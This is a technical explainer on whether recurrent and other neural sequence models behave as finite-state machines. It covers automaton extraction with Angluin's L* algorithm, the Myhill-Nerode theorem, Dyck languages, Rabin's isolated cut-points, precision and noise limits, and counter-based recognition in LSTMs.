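# When neural sequence models are not finite-state machines

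## Finite-state machines and how L* learns them from a network

Automaton extraction builds a small symbolic machine that reproduces the behaviour of a trained neural network, so that people can read and verify the machine instead of the network. The machine is usually a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has finitely many states, reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. Researchers have extracted DFAs since the 1990s, mostly from recurrent networks, which also read a string one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers at each step.

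Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained two recurrent networks to classify strings by whether their parentheses balance. The strings also contained the letters a to z. Each network had roughly 44,600 training examples, with parentheses nested up to eleven levels deep. Both networks classified every training example correctly.

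Suppose a user wants one of these networks to filter input for a program that crashes on unbalanced strings. The perfect score covers only 44,600 strings out of infinitely many, and during extraction Weiss and colleagues found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepts. Nobody can check by eye how a hundred or more real numbers change with each character. But a DFA that tracks nesting down to level eleven needs only 13 states, so it fits on a page, and a standard algorithm can decide whether it accepts any string from some forbidden regular set.

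Some work on language models now has the same motive. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a restricted kind of transformer with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose transitions carry numbers. It also adds a statistical test meant to show when users can fairly reason about the automaton instead of the model.

Checking the machine instead of the network makes sense only if both accept the same strings, or nearly so. No DFA accepts exactly the strings of balanced parentheses, which follows from a theorem from the 1950s.

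### Regular languages and the Myhill-Nerode theorem

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, possibly the empty sequence ε. A language here is any set of strings.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string from the start state ends in an accepting state. For example, a DFA with two states can accept exactly the binary strings with an even number of 1s. It starts in "even", its only accepting state, switches states on each 1, and stays in the same state on each 0. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

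To find out whether a language is regular, one can ignore machines altogether and look at prefixes. Take two strings u and v as beginnings of longer strings. They are equivalent for a language L if no continuation tells them apart, which Holzer and Rauch (2023), in *On Minimal Pumping Constants for Regular Languages*, write as

u ~ v if and only if, for every string w, uw ∈ L ⇔ vw ∈ L.

The relation sorts all prefixes into classes. Each class is a behavioural state of the language, because a prefix's class alone determines which continuations give a string in the language. The even-number-of-1s language has two classes, one for prefixes with an even number of 1s and one for prefixes with an odd number.

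The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many such classes. Its smallest DFA then has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states. Since the definition of these classes depends only on which strings belong to L, the theorem also applies when a neural network decides membership.

The language aⁿbⁿ is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If i and j differ, appending bⁱ to aⁱ gives a string in the language, but appending bⁱ to aʲ does not. So no two of the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on are equivalent. There are therefore infinitely many classes, so no DFA accepts aⁿbⁿ.

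A finite-state machine can't recognize balanced brackets either, for the same reason. Adding i closing brackets balances a string of i opening brackets, but not a string of j opening brackets when j differs from i. The machine would therefore need a separate state for each number of unclosed brackets, and that number has no upper limit.

(Textbooks often prove non-regularity with the pumping lemma, which states that every long enough string of a regular language contains a piece that one can repeat or delete without leaving the language. The lemma gives only a necessary condition. Holzer and Rauch mention a non-regular language that passes it: the strings of a's, b's and c's with at least one a, then equal numbers of b's and c's, together with all strings of b's followed by c's. The prefixes ab, abb, abbb and so on still fall into infinitely many classes, so Myhill-Nerode catches it.)

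### Dyck languages

Dyck-1 is the language of balanced strings over one kind of bracket. Dyck-k has k kinds of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. For example, ([]) belongs to Dyck-2, but ([)] does not, even though it has the right number of each symbol. So for k ≥ 2, counting brackets is not enough, and a recognizer must track which ones are open and in what order.

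Nesting depth is the largest number of brackets open at the same time in a string, so () has depth one and (()) has depth two. Dyck-(k,m) is Dyck-k restricted to depth m or less. It is regular because there are finitely many lists of at most m open brackets. For a single kind of bracket, the smallest DFA has m + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to m and one that rejects strings that have closed an unopened bracket or exceeded depth m. Letters between the brackets, as in the networks of Weiss and colleagues, add no states because they don't affect what may follow.

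### Turning a network into an acceptor

A DFA accepts or rejects each input string, but most networks output numbers. An acceptor is a network together with a rule that turns its output into accept or reject.

As Weiss and colleagues note, a recurrent network trained as a classifier is already a deterministic state machine. It starts from an initial state vector. One function computes the next vector from the current one and the incoming symbol, and a second function labels each vector "accept" or "reject". But the states are vectors of real numbers, and there may be infinitely many of them.

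After each prefix, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next symbol and for a special end-of-string symbol, but it doesn't accept or reject strings. The usual way to turn it into an acceptor is to set a threshold t. The acceptor accepts a string if the model gives each symbol a probability of at least t given the symbols before it, and gives the end-of-string symbol a probability of at least t after the last one. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule to define which strings a recurrent network counts as generating.

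The choice of t affects which strings the acceptor accepts. Suppose a model has read (( and gives a probability of 0.45 to another opening bracket, 0.54 to a closing one and 0.01 to the end of the string. With t = 0.05, the acceptor correctly rejects the string ((. With t = 0.005, it accepts the string, provided that the model gave both opening brackets high enough probabilities. Too high a threshold excludes legal but rare continuations. A single trained model therefore gives a family of languages, and the choice of t determines which one is the extraction target, the language that the procedure is supposed to recover.

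Putting the threshold on the probability of the whole string would not work here, because the acceptor would then accept only finitely many strings. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 1/t strings can reach t. Every finite set is regular, so the accepted set would be regular whatever the model had learned about unlimited nesting.

### L* on a small regular language

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an unknown regular language by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string is in the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether the DFA that L* currently proposes, called the hypothesis, is correct. If it is wrong, the teacher also returns a counterexample, which is a string that the hypothesis misclassifies.

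The learner records the answers it receives in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. The upper part of the table holds the prefixes that represent states, and the lower part holds each of those prefixes extended by one symbol, which is used to determine the transitions. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix in the table separates them, so they belong to different Myhill-Nerode classes. Prefixes with the same row may still belong to different classes, because the table may lack the suffix that separates them.

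For example, L* can learn the set of strings over {0, 1} with an even number of 1s. The table starts with ε as its only upper prefix and its only suffix. Membership queries give "yes" for ε, "yes" for 0 and "no" for 1. The lower row for 1 contains "no", unlike the only upper row, which contains "yes". A transition on 1 would therefore lead to a state that the table does not have yet. Such a table is called "not closed", and L* fixes it by moving the prefix 1 to the upper part and querying its extensions, 10 and 11.

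| Prefix | Part of the table | Suffix ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | yes |
| 1 | upper | no |
| 0 | lower | yes |
| 10 | lower | no |
| 11 | lower | yes |

Every lower row now matches an upper one, so the table is closed and the learner can build a hypothesis. Each distinct upper row becomes a state. The row of ε is the start state, and it accepts because its entry under ε is "yes". The rows also give the transitions. From the start state, 0 leads back to the start state, because the row of 0 is "yes", and 1 leads to the second state, whose row is "no". From the second state, 0 leads to the same state, because the row of 10 is "no", and 1 leads to the start state. This is the two-state machine described earlier. The teacher approves it, and L* stops after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

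The run was too easy to need a counterexample, but L* needs them for a slightly harder language, the strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) ran their program on this language in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*. The first closed table again has two distinct rows, and the resulting DFA has a rejecting state that it stays in when it reads b. It therefore rejects bb, which is in the language, so the teacher returns bb as a counterexample. L* then adds bb and its prefixes to the upper part of the table.

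This makes the table inconsistent. The prefixes a and b have the same row, a single "no", so they count as one state. But aa is in the language and ba is not, and one state cannot have two different successors on the same letter. L* repairs the table by adding the suffix a, which gives the two prefixes different rows.

The next hypothesis has three states and wrongly accepts bab. After L* adds this counterexample to the table, b and ba have the same row, even though bb is in the language and bab is not. L* therefore adds the suffix b, which produces a fourth distinct row. The resulting four-state DFA is correct, with one state for each combination of odd and even.

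Versions of the algorithm differ in how they use a counterexample. *Angluin-Style Learning of NFA* (Bollig, Habermehl and colleagues, 2008) describes Angluin's original version, which adds all prefixes of the counterexample as rows, and an alternative that adds all its suffixes as columns, so that inconsistency never arises.

### Why L* terminates, and on what condition

If a language has n Myhill-Nerode classes, L* is guaranteed to finish after proposing at most n hypotheses. Prefixes in the same class have the same row whatever suffixes the table contains, so the table can never have more than n distinct rows. Each genuine counterexample adds at least one distinct row once L* has made the table closed and consistent again.

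Mascherbauer and Aichernig proved this in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, for the program that actually runs. They separate two requirements on the teacher that textbooks usually combine. If every counterexample is genuine, L* terminates and its final DFA is never larger than the smallest DFA for the language. For that DFA to be correct, the teacher must also approve only correct hypotheses. A teacher that only tries some random strings meets the first requirement but not the second. So when L* stops with a wrong answer for a regular language, its DFA always has too few states, because it has merged prefixes that the language distinguishes.

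All of this assumes that the language is regular. The Lean program requires a proof of regularity to construct a teacher, because one cannot tell from an arbitrary yes-or-no function whether the set it describes is regular. A trained network comes with no such proof. If it tracks unlimited depth, the number of classes is infinite, so the number of states has no upper bound.

### A network as the teacher

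When a network is the teacher, membership queries are trivial, because one can run the network on the string and check whether it accepts. Equivalence queries are hard because the network's states do not come as a finite list to compare with the hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries with a second, rougher finite machine. They divide the space of hidden-state vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one abstract state. From the network's initial vector, they explore breadth-first, feeding in every symbol and noting which region the new vector lands in. The first vector to reach a region determines whether that region accepts or rejects and where its transitions lead. At the same time, they run the same strings through the hypothesis. If the network and the hypothesis classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample.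 A subtler conflict arises when two prefixes land in the same region but lead to different states of the hypothesis. Because L* always proposes a minimal DFA, some suffix must separate those two states, so they append that suffix to both prefixes and run the network on the results. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the prefixes do differ and the region was too coarse, so the researchers split it with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with a wide margin, and restart the comparison. They approve the hypothesis when the exploration finishes without a conflict.

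The method accepts a counterexample only if the network's output confirms it, so every state in the extracted DFA reflects a real distinction in the network's behaviour. Earlier extraction methods lacked this guarantee because they fixed the regions of the hidden state space in advance, and a poor division could add states that matched no such distinction. When Weiss and colleagues tried one of these methods on their networks, dividing each dimension of the hidden state into two intervals, it often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

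The new method did well on small regular languages. It took under two seconds to recover the correct DFA from each of seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages over {0, 1}. It was also tested on 54 networks trained on randomly generated regular languages, with a limit of 30 seconds per extraction, and converged on exactly the language the network had trained on in 36 cases.

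However, convergence shows only that the hypothesis DFA agrees with the abstraction, not that it is equivalent to the network. The abstraction classifies a whole region by the first vector that reached it, and other vectors in that region may behave differently on strings that the exploration never tried. This risk is greatest at the start, when there are few regions and both machines are crude enough to agree by accident. Weiss and colleagues guard against it by checking one accepted and one rejected example at every equivalence query, and by making the first split much finer than the later ones. Even so, one of the 54 extractions stopped at a two-state DFA that matched its network poorly.

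## When a real-valued network has infinitely many states

A recurrent network's hidden vectors consist of real numbers, so they can take infinitely many values. This alone does not show that the network has infinitely many behavioural states and that no DFA can match it, although that is sometimes true. The distinction between vectors and behavioural states matters for extraction, because L* can terminate on a network with infinitely many vectors as long as the network has finitely many behavioural states.

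### Vectors and behavioural states

Written out in full, the tempting argument has four steps:

1. The network's vectors consist of real numbers.
2. So the network reaches infinitely many vectors over all input strings.
3. So it has infinitely many behavioural states.
4. So the language it accepts is not regular.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, although step 4 follows from step 3 by the Myhill-Nerode theorem. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) shows how to turn any DFA into a recurrent network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has one hidden unit for each pair of a symbol and a DFA state. Each unit could hold any non-negative number, but with the paper's weights, exactly one unit holds 1 at any time and the others hold 0, so the network can reach only finitely many vectors.

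Step 3 does not follow from step 2 either. Two prefixes that lead to the same vector have the same behavioural state, because the network's later behaviour depends only on that vector and the symbols still to come. But two different vectors also share a behavioural state if they lead to the same answers on every continuation. The network therefore has at most as many behavioural states as vectors, and may have far fewer. Its language must be regular if it has finitely many vectors, but may or may not be regular if it has infinitely many.

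### One unit, two thresholds

Consider a network with a single hidden number h. It starts at 0, and when the network reads a bit x, h changes to h/2 + x/2. On the input 1011, h takes the values 1/2, 1/4, 5/8 and 13/16, which in binary are 0.1, 0.01, 0.101 and 0.1101. Each update shifts the digits one place to the right and writes the new bit directly after the point, so h is the whole input read backwards as a binary fraction.

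The unit reaches infinitely many values. For example, the strings 1, 10, 100, ... give 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... The unit can reach every finite binary fraction from 0 up to but not including 1 if it is fed the fraction's digits in reverse order. These values are dense, meaning that at least one lies between any two different numbers in that range.

Now suppose the network accepts when h is at least 1/2. If the last bit was 1, h is 1/2 plus something non-negative, so the network accepts. If the last bit was 0, h is half of a number below 1, so the network rejects. It also rejects the empty string. The language is therefore the set of strings that end in 1. Although the unit stores its entire input, the language has only two behavioural states, because acceptance depends only on the last bit. The empty continuation separates prefixes that end in 1 from all other prefixes. Any longer continuation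 separates no prefixes, because its own last bit determines the answer.

(If the rule is "greater than 1/2" instead, the number of behavioural states is three. The string 1 gives exactly 1/2, so the network now rejects it, and it accepts a string that ends in 1 only if there was an earlier 1.)

An irrational threshold λ between 0 and 1 changes the picture completely. Write h(u) for the value after the string u. If a continuation w has k bits, reading it shifts the digits of h(u) by k places, so

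h(uw) = h(w) + h(u)/2ᵏ.

The network therefore accepts uw exactly when h(u) is greater than 2ᵏ(λ − h(w)), so each continuation w sets a threshold that the prefix's value must exceed. If w consists of the first k binary digits of λ in reverse order, then h(w) is λ cut off after k digits. The threshold is then the fraction tₖ formed by λ's remaining digits, which equals 2ᵏλ minus an integer.

The numbers t₀, t₁, t₂, … are all different. If tⱼ equalled tₖ for different j and k, then (2ᵏ − 2ʲ)λ would be an integer, which is impossible because λ is irrational. Take any N of these numbers in increasing order. The unit can reach a value between each neighbouring pair, so we can choose N − 1 prefixes, one for each gap. At least one of the N numbers lies between the values of any two of these prefixes. When the continuation for that number is added to both prefixes, the network accepts one of the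 resulting strings and rejects the other. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the network has infinitely many behavioural states, and its language is not regular.

For example, let λ be 1/√2, which is about 0.7071 and begins 0.10110101 in binary. The prefixes 1 and 101 have the values 0.5 and 0.625, and the network rejects both. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them is 0101101, because t₇ is about 0.51 and none of t₀ to t₆ lies between 0.5 and 0.625. After this continuation, the values are about 0.70703, just below the threshold, and 0.70801, just above it.

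The same formula shows why a finite-state machine can replace this unit when the threshold is a rational number p/q. For every continuation, h is then compared with a multiple of 1/q. Only q such multiples lie in the range of h, so they divide the prefixes into at most q + 1 classes.

This depends on the unit as well as the threshold. In *Cut Languages in Rational Bases*, Šíma and Savický study units that multiply their value by a fixed rational number between −1 and 1 and add a rational number for each symbol. They prove that any such unit with a threshold accepts either a regular language or one that is not even context-free, meaning that no machine with a single unlimited stack accepts it. A single unit of this kind therefore cannot accept aⁿbⁿ or balanced brackets, which are context-free. One of their examples corresponds to a unit that changes h to 2h/3 + x and accepts below 40/57. Every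 number in it is rational, but the remainders, which take the place of tₖ here, never have to repeat, and the language is not regular.

### Rabin's isolated cut-points

The h/2 unit predates its use in neural networks. Rabin (1963), in *Probabilistic Automata*, studied finite automata that move to their next state at random, with fixed probabilities for each state and symbol. Such an automaton accepts a string if the probability of ending in an accepting state exceeds a chosen number, the cut-point. Rabin's example, which he credits to E. F. Moore, has two states, a starting state A and an accepting state B. A 1 moves it from A to B with probability 1/2, a 0 moves it from B to A with probability 1/2, and otherwise it stays where it is. If h is the probability of being in B, a 0 changes it to h/2 and a 1 changes it to h/2 + 1/2.

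Rabin showed by a counting argument that some cut-points give non-regular languages. Since the values of h are dense, different cut-points give different languages, and there are uncountably many cut-points but only countably many DFAs. He also remarked, without proof, that rational cut-points give regular languages.

Rabin then asked when such a machine can be used in practice. One could test whether it accepts a string by running it on the string many times and counting how often it ends in an accepting state. But the number of runs needed depends on how close the acceptance probability is to the cut-point, which is unknown. He therefore called a cut-point λ isolated if, for some δ > 0, every string's acceptance probability differs from λ by at least δ. He proved that a probabilistic automaton with an isolated cut-point accepts a regular language. If the automaton has n states, one of them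 accepting, a DFA with at most (1 + 1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹ states accepts the same language.

The proof compares the state probabilities after different prefixes. If two prefixes belong to different behavioural states, some continuation gives one an acceptance probability of at least λ + δ and the other at most λ − δ. For both prefixes, this probability is an average of the same numbers between 0 and 1, weighted by the state probabilities after the prefix. For the two averages to differ by at least 2δ, the two lists of state probabilities must differ by at least 2δ in total. Only finitely many lists of n probabilities can all be that far apart.

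This does not explain why the h/2 unit recognizes a regular language at the threshold 1/2, because that threshold is not isolated. After k ones and a zero, h is 1/2 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 as k grows. No other threshold is isolated for this unit either, because its values are dense. An isolated cut-point is therefore sufficient for regularity but not necessary.

Changing the unit's update to h/3 + 2x/3 produces isolated thresholds. The value of h then encodes the input backwards in base 3, with the digits 0 and 2. Strings that end in 0 give values below 1/3, and strings that end in 1 give values of at least 2/3. The threshold 1/2 therefore has a margin of 1/6, for which Rabin's bound allows a DFA of up to seven states, although two are enough. Rabin used the probabilistic form of this unit to show that the DFA can still be large. For each n, a suitable threshold makes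 the unit accept the strings that end in at least n ones, and this threshold approaches 1 as n grows. The smallest DFA for this language has n + 1 states, while the probabilistic automaton has two states for every n. The margin is 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, so Rabin's bound is 1 + 3ⁿ⁺¹.

Kilian (1985) proved in *Two Undecidability Results in Probabilistic Automata Theory* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a cut-point is isolated.

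The theorem also needs the numbers to be probabilities. Suppose a unit adds 1 for every a, subtracts 1 for every b, and accepts when its value exceeds 1/2. Its values are all integers, so the threshold has a margin of 1/2. Yet it accepts the strings with more a's than b's, which do not form a regular language, for the same reason as aⁿbⁿ. Rabin's proof fails here because infinitely many integers can all be at least 1 apart. *Regularity of languages defined by formal series with isolated cut point* (Bertoni, Bianchi and D'Alessandro, 2012) gives additional conditions under which isolation does guarantee regularity for functions more general than acceptance probabilities.

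### Finer distinctions or larger values

A network with a fixed number of units can therefore have infinitely many behavioural states in two ways. The h/2 unit with an irrational threshold makes ever finer distinctions within a bounded range, while the unit that adds and subtracts 1 takes values that grow without bound. Bounded states must include some that differ by arbitrarily small amounts, because infinitely many points in a bounded region cannot all stay a fixed distance apart, whereas the values of a counter can stay a full unit apart.

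How a network can have infinitely many states depends on its architecture. Many recurrent networks pass every hidden number through a squashing function such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, so they can only do it by making ever finer distinctions within that range. The memory cell of an LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, can hold a counter because its value can grow without limit.

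*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) analyzes networks in the limit where all their weights are multiplied by a factor that goes to infinity. In this limit every tanh unit outputs −1 or 1, so a simple recurrent network with k units has at most 2ᵏ different hidden vectors, however long the input, but an LSTM with k memory cells can have on the order of nᵏ different states after n symbols. The limit rules out strategies that rely on fine intermediate values. Merrill notes that real networks can learn such strategies, so his result describes an idealized version of a trained network.

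*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) finds a similar pattern in networks designed by hand to carry out any computation. In each network, either the precision of a number or an address in an external memory takes more values on longer inputs.

### A stack inside a number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) made the best-known use of ever finer distinctions in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*. They proved that a finite recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1.

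The network stores a stack of bits in one number g. An empty stack is 0. Otherwise g is a fraction in base 4 whose digits, from the top of the stack down, are 1 for each stored 0 and 3 for each stored 1. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic:

- Pushing a 0 changes g to g/4 + 1/4, and pushing a 1 changes it to g/4 + 3/4.
- Popping a 0 changes g to 4g − 1, and popping a 1 changes it to 4g − 3.
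- The top bit is σ(4g − 2).
- The stack is empty if σ(4g) is 0, and non-empty if it is 1.

Pushing 0, 1 and 1, for example, gives 0.25, 0.8125 and 0.953125. One pop then gives 4 × 0.953125 − 3 = 0.8125 again.

The choice of digits leaves gaps between the possible values of g. If the top bit is 0, g lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, g is at least 3/4. The function σ can therefore give exactly 0 in one case and exactly 1 in the other. With ordinary binary digits, values with a top bit of 0 would come arbitrarily close to values with a top bit of 1, and a stack of zeros would have the same encoding as an empty one.

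Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one holding the part to the left of the reading head and the other the part to the right. Other units implement the machine's finite control. Siegelmann and Sontag used 1,058 units for a universal machine. To simulate T steps of a computation, the network takes about 4T updates, plus a number proportional to the input length. It follows that no verification algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether a given unit will ever take the value 0.

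Rabin's argument does not make this network's language regular, even though the network has a bounded range and outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the network uses a pop operation. Random transitions never increase the total difference between two lists of state probabilities, but each pop multiplies the difference between two stack values by four. Repeated pops can move a difference from the hundredth digit to the first, where it affects the answer.

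The construction requires unlimited time and unlimited precision, which ordinary networks do not have. It needs unlimited time after the end of the input because a Turing machine may run for any number of steps. A network that runs in real time performs one update per input symbol and must produce its output immediately after the last symbol. The construction needs unlimited precision because every pushed bit adds two binary digits to g.

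A network can recognize a non-regular language without the extra time. Korsky and Berwick built a ReLU network with six hidden units that recognizes Dyck-k in real time, given arbitrary precision. It stores the open brackets as digits in base 2k + 1, where k is the number of kinds of bracket. Two units hold the stack, and the other four detect and record a wrong closing bracket.

Precision is the harder limit. According to *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018), a 32-bit floating-point number reaches its limit after roughly 15 pushes of 0 by g/4 + 1/4. At two bits per push, 32 bits could hold at most 16 pushes. The exact limit is 12, because a standard 32-bit float uses some of its bits for the sign and exponent and has 24 significant binary digits, while a stack of n zeros needs 2n − 1. The thirteenth push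 rounds back to the value after the twelfth, so from then on the network can't distinguish a stack of 12 zeros from a stack of 13.

Weiss and colleagues also doubt that training would find such a carefully balanced arrangement of weights in the first place.

### What noise leaves of the language class

Physical devices have noise as well as limited precision, and noise corrupts a number's least significant digits first. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that networks with analog noise can recognize only regular languages. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, determined which regular languages networks can still recognize when the noise is Gaussian or similar.

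In the setting of Maass and Sontag, the state is a vector in a closed and bounded set, such as all vectors with entries between −1 and 1. In each step, the network computes a function of the current state and the input symbol, adds a random vector drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and maps the result back into the bounded set. The network takes a fixed number of steps per symbol, possibly more than one. It recognizes a language with reliability ε > 0 if, immediately after the last symbol, it is in an accepting state with probability at least 1/2 + ε for every string in the language and at most 1/2 − ε for every other string. The same ε must work for strings of all lengths, so 1/2 is an isolated cut-point.

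Which regular languages a noisy network can recognize depends on how far the noise can move its state. Maass and Orponen showed that networks can still recognize all regular languages if the noise never exceeds a small enough bound. Maass and Sontag instead assume that noise can move the network from any state into the same region in a single step, with a probability density above a fixed positive constant. Gaussian noise meets this condition however small its variance.

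Under this assumption, networks can recognize exactly the languages of the form E₁ ∪ U\*E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are finite sets of strings and U\*E₂ contains every string that ends in a member of E₂. Apart from finitely many short strings, whether a string is accepted can depend only on its last few symbols. A network can therefore recognize the strings that end in 0 but not those that begin with 0, although a DFA needs only three states for the latter. It also cannot recognize the strings with an even number of 1s. Balanced brackets of limited depth are unrecognizable too, because an error at the start of the string must still cause rejection at the end.

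At each step, with at least some fixed probability c, the noise puts the network in a state that does not depend on the previous one. After r steps, the earlier state can therefore change the acceptance probability by at most (1 − c)ʳ. Once this is smaller than 2ε, it is too small to move the acceptance probability from 1/2 − ε to 1/2 + ε, so symbols before the last r cannot affect the verdict. For the converse, Maass and Sontag construct a network that stores the most recent symbols, with weights so large that the noise hardly matters. Rabin had already found the same class of languages for probabilistic automata in which every transition has a positive probability.

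The result concerns strings of unlimited length, and the network can take a very long time to forget. If c is one in a billion and ε is 1/4, the proof only guarantees that the network has forgotten its earlier state after about 700 million symbols. So a network with weak Gaussian noise may recognize "begins with 0" very reliably on every string it ever receives.

The theorems also apply less to counters than to stacks, because they require a bounded set of states. If a counter rounds its value to the nearest integer before adding or subtracting 1, and the noise is always smaller than 1/2, the rounding removes the noise at every step and the count stays correct forever.

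Most trained networks run on digital hardware, where repeating a calculation in the same order gives the same rounding errors. The noise theorems therefore don't prove that any particular trained network is finite-state. They do show that a network with a bounded range can't keep infinitely many behavioural states once noise is added. Merrill reports that adding noise during training seems to make it harder for a network to learn strategies that his infinite-weight limit excludes.

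### Three precision regimes

The number of bits a network has for each stored number limits how finely it can distinguish values and how large those values can be. The literature mostly uses three regimes. With exact reals or rationals, the number of bits is unlimited. With log precision, it may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n. With fixed precision, it is the same for all inputs. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) adds polynomial precision, where the number of bits may grow like a power of n.

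The table applies each regime to a single stored number, which holds either a base-4 stack or a counter.

| Regime | Bits for input length n | Greatest stack depth | Greatest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Log precision | c · log₂ n | about (c/2) · log₂ n | about nᶜ |
| Fixed precision | k | about k/2 | about 2ᵏ |

A counter or a stack can give a network infinitely many states, but log precision leaves too few bits for a stack that grows in proportion to the input. A counter that goes up to n needs only about log₂ n bits, so the network can still count every symbol. But a string that starts with n/2 opening brackets needs about n bits for its stack, which is far more than log precision allows when the string is long. Merrill assumes both log precision and real-time computation because he considers the combination closer to how people train networks.

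*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) shows that a Turing machine using memory proportional to log n, where n is the input length, can recognize any language that a log-precision recurrent network recognizes. If the network has polynomial precision, a Turing machine can recognize the language in polynomial time.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a fixed-precision network storing D numbers of k bits each can store at most 2ᵏᴰ different vectors, and therefore has no more behavioural states than that. For ten 32-bit numbers, the limit is 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, so a DFA exists, but nobody could list all its states.

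Fixed precision also changes the update, because the network has to round. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) points out that an update that only multiplies by constants and adds can become nonlinear when its numbers have finitely many bits. Suppose the h/2 unit keeps b binary digits after the point and rounds down. Each update then drops the oldest stored bit, so h holds only the last b bits of the input. Those bits decide whether the network accepts, so the language is regular for any threshold, even 1/√2.

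## How recurrent networks count

Researchers have found cells in trained LSTMs that behave like the counter described earlier, adding 1 for every a and subtracting 1 for every b. They compare these networks with counter machines, which are finite automata that also store a few integers, to work out which languages the networks can recognize.

### Real-time counter machines

In their paper on finite precision, Weiss and colleagues define a simple counter machine. It has finitely many states and k counters that start at 0. For each counter, the input symbol determines whether the machine adds 1, subtracts 1, resets the counter to 0 or leaves it alone. The next state depends on the symbol, the current state and which counters are at 0. The machine accepts or rejects according to its final state and which counters are then at 0. It can only test whether a counter is at 0, so a counter at 5 has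 the same immediate effect as one at 500.

The machine works in real time. If it could take extra steps, two counters would be enough to simulate any Turing machine.

A machine with one counter and three states can recognize aⁿbⁿ. It starts in state A and moves to state B at the first b. If an a follows a b, it moves to a rejecting state that it never leaves. The counter goes up on every a and down on every b, and the machine accepts if it ends in state B with the counter at 0. It accepts aabb, where the counter takes the values 1, 2, 1 and 0, and rejects aab, where the counter ends at 1.

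With a second counter, a network can also recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The first counter goes up on a and down on b, and the second goes up on b and down on c. Dyck-1 needs only one counter, plus a rejecting state that the network enters if it reads a closing bracket when the counter is at 0.

The languages that counter machines recognize do not match any level of the usual hierarchy, in which regular languages lie inside the context-free languages, which lie inside the context-sensitive ones. Counter machines can recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive but not context-free. Yet they cannot recognize some simple context-free languages, such as the palindromes of a's and b's with an x in the middle, like abbxbba.

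The proof works by counting configurations. After m symbols, each counter holds an integer between −m and m, so a machine with q states and k counters has at most q(2m + 1)ᵏ configurations. There are 2ᵐ strings of m a's and b's, which is more than the number of configurations once m is large enough. With four states and two counters, this happens at m = 12, where there are 4,096 strings but at most 2,500 configurations. Two different strings u and v must then lead to the same configuration. If x and then the reverse of u follow, the machine gives the same answer for both, although only the string that begins with u is a palindrome. The same argument shows that these machines cannot recognize Dyck-2, because each of the 2ᵐ sequences of m opening brackets needs a different sequence of closing brackets.

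If counter updates may also depend on which counters are at 0, the machine does not need states. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) replaces the states with extra counters and marks the current state by setting at most one of these counters to 1 at a time.

### Counters in LSTMs and ReLU networks

An LSTM's memory cell stores a number c. At each step, the network changes it to

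c′ = f·c + i·g.

The forget gate f and the input gate i come from a sigmoid function, so they lie between 0 and 1, while the candidate value g comes from tanh and lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its previous output. Large weights saturate these values, pushing them close to the ends of their ranges, and the cell then performs the four counter operations.

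| Operation | f | i | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Leave unchanged | 1 | 0 | any |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

The cell's output is tanh(c′) times a third gate. When that gate is 1, a counter at 0 outputs 0, a positive integer outputs at least 0.76, and a negative integer outputs at most −0.76, so the rest of the network can easily test for zero. Comparing two counters is much harder, because cells at 10 and 11 both output values within a hundred-millionth of 1. A network that has to compare two numbers therefore works better if it stores their difference in one cell.

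An LSTM can do more than the simple machine because its gates also depend on the previous output. Weiss and colleagues mention the language aⁿbaⁿ, for which the letter a must raise the counter before the b and lower it after.

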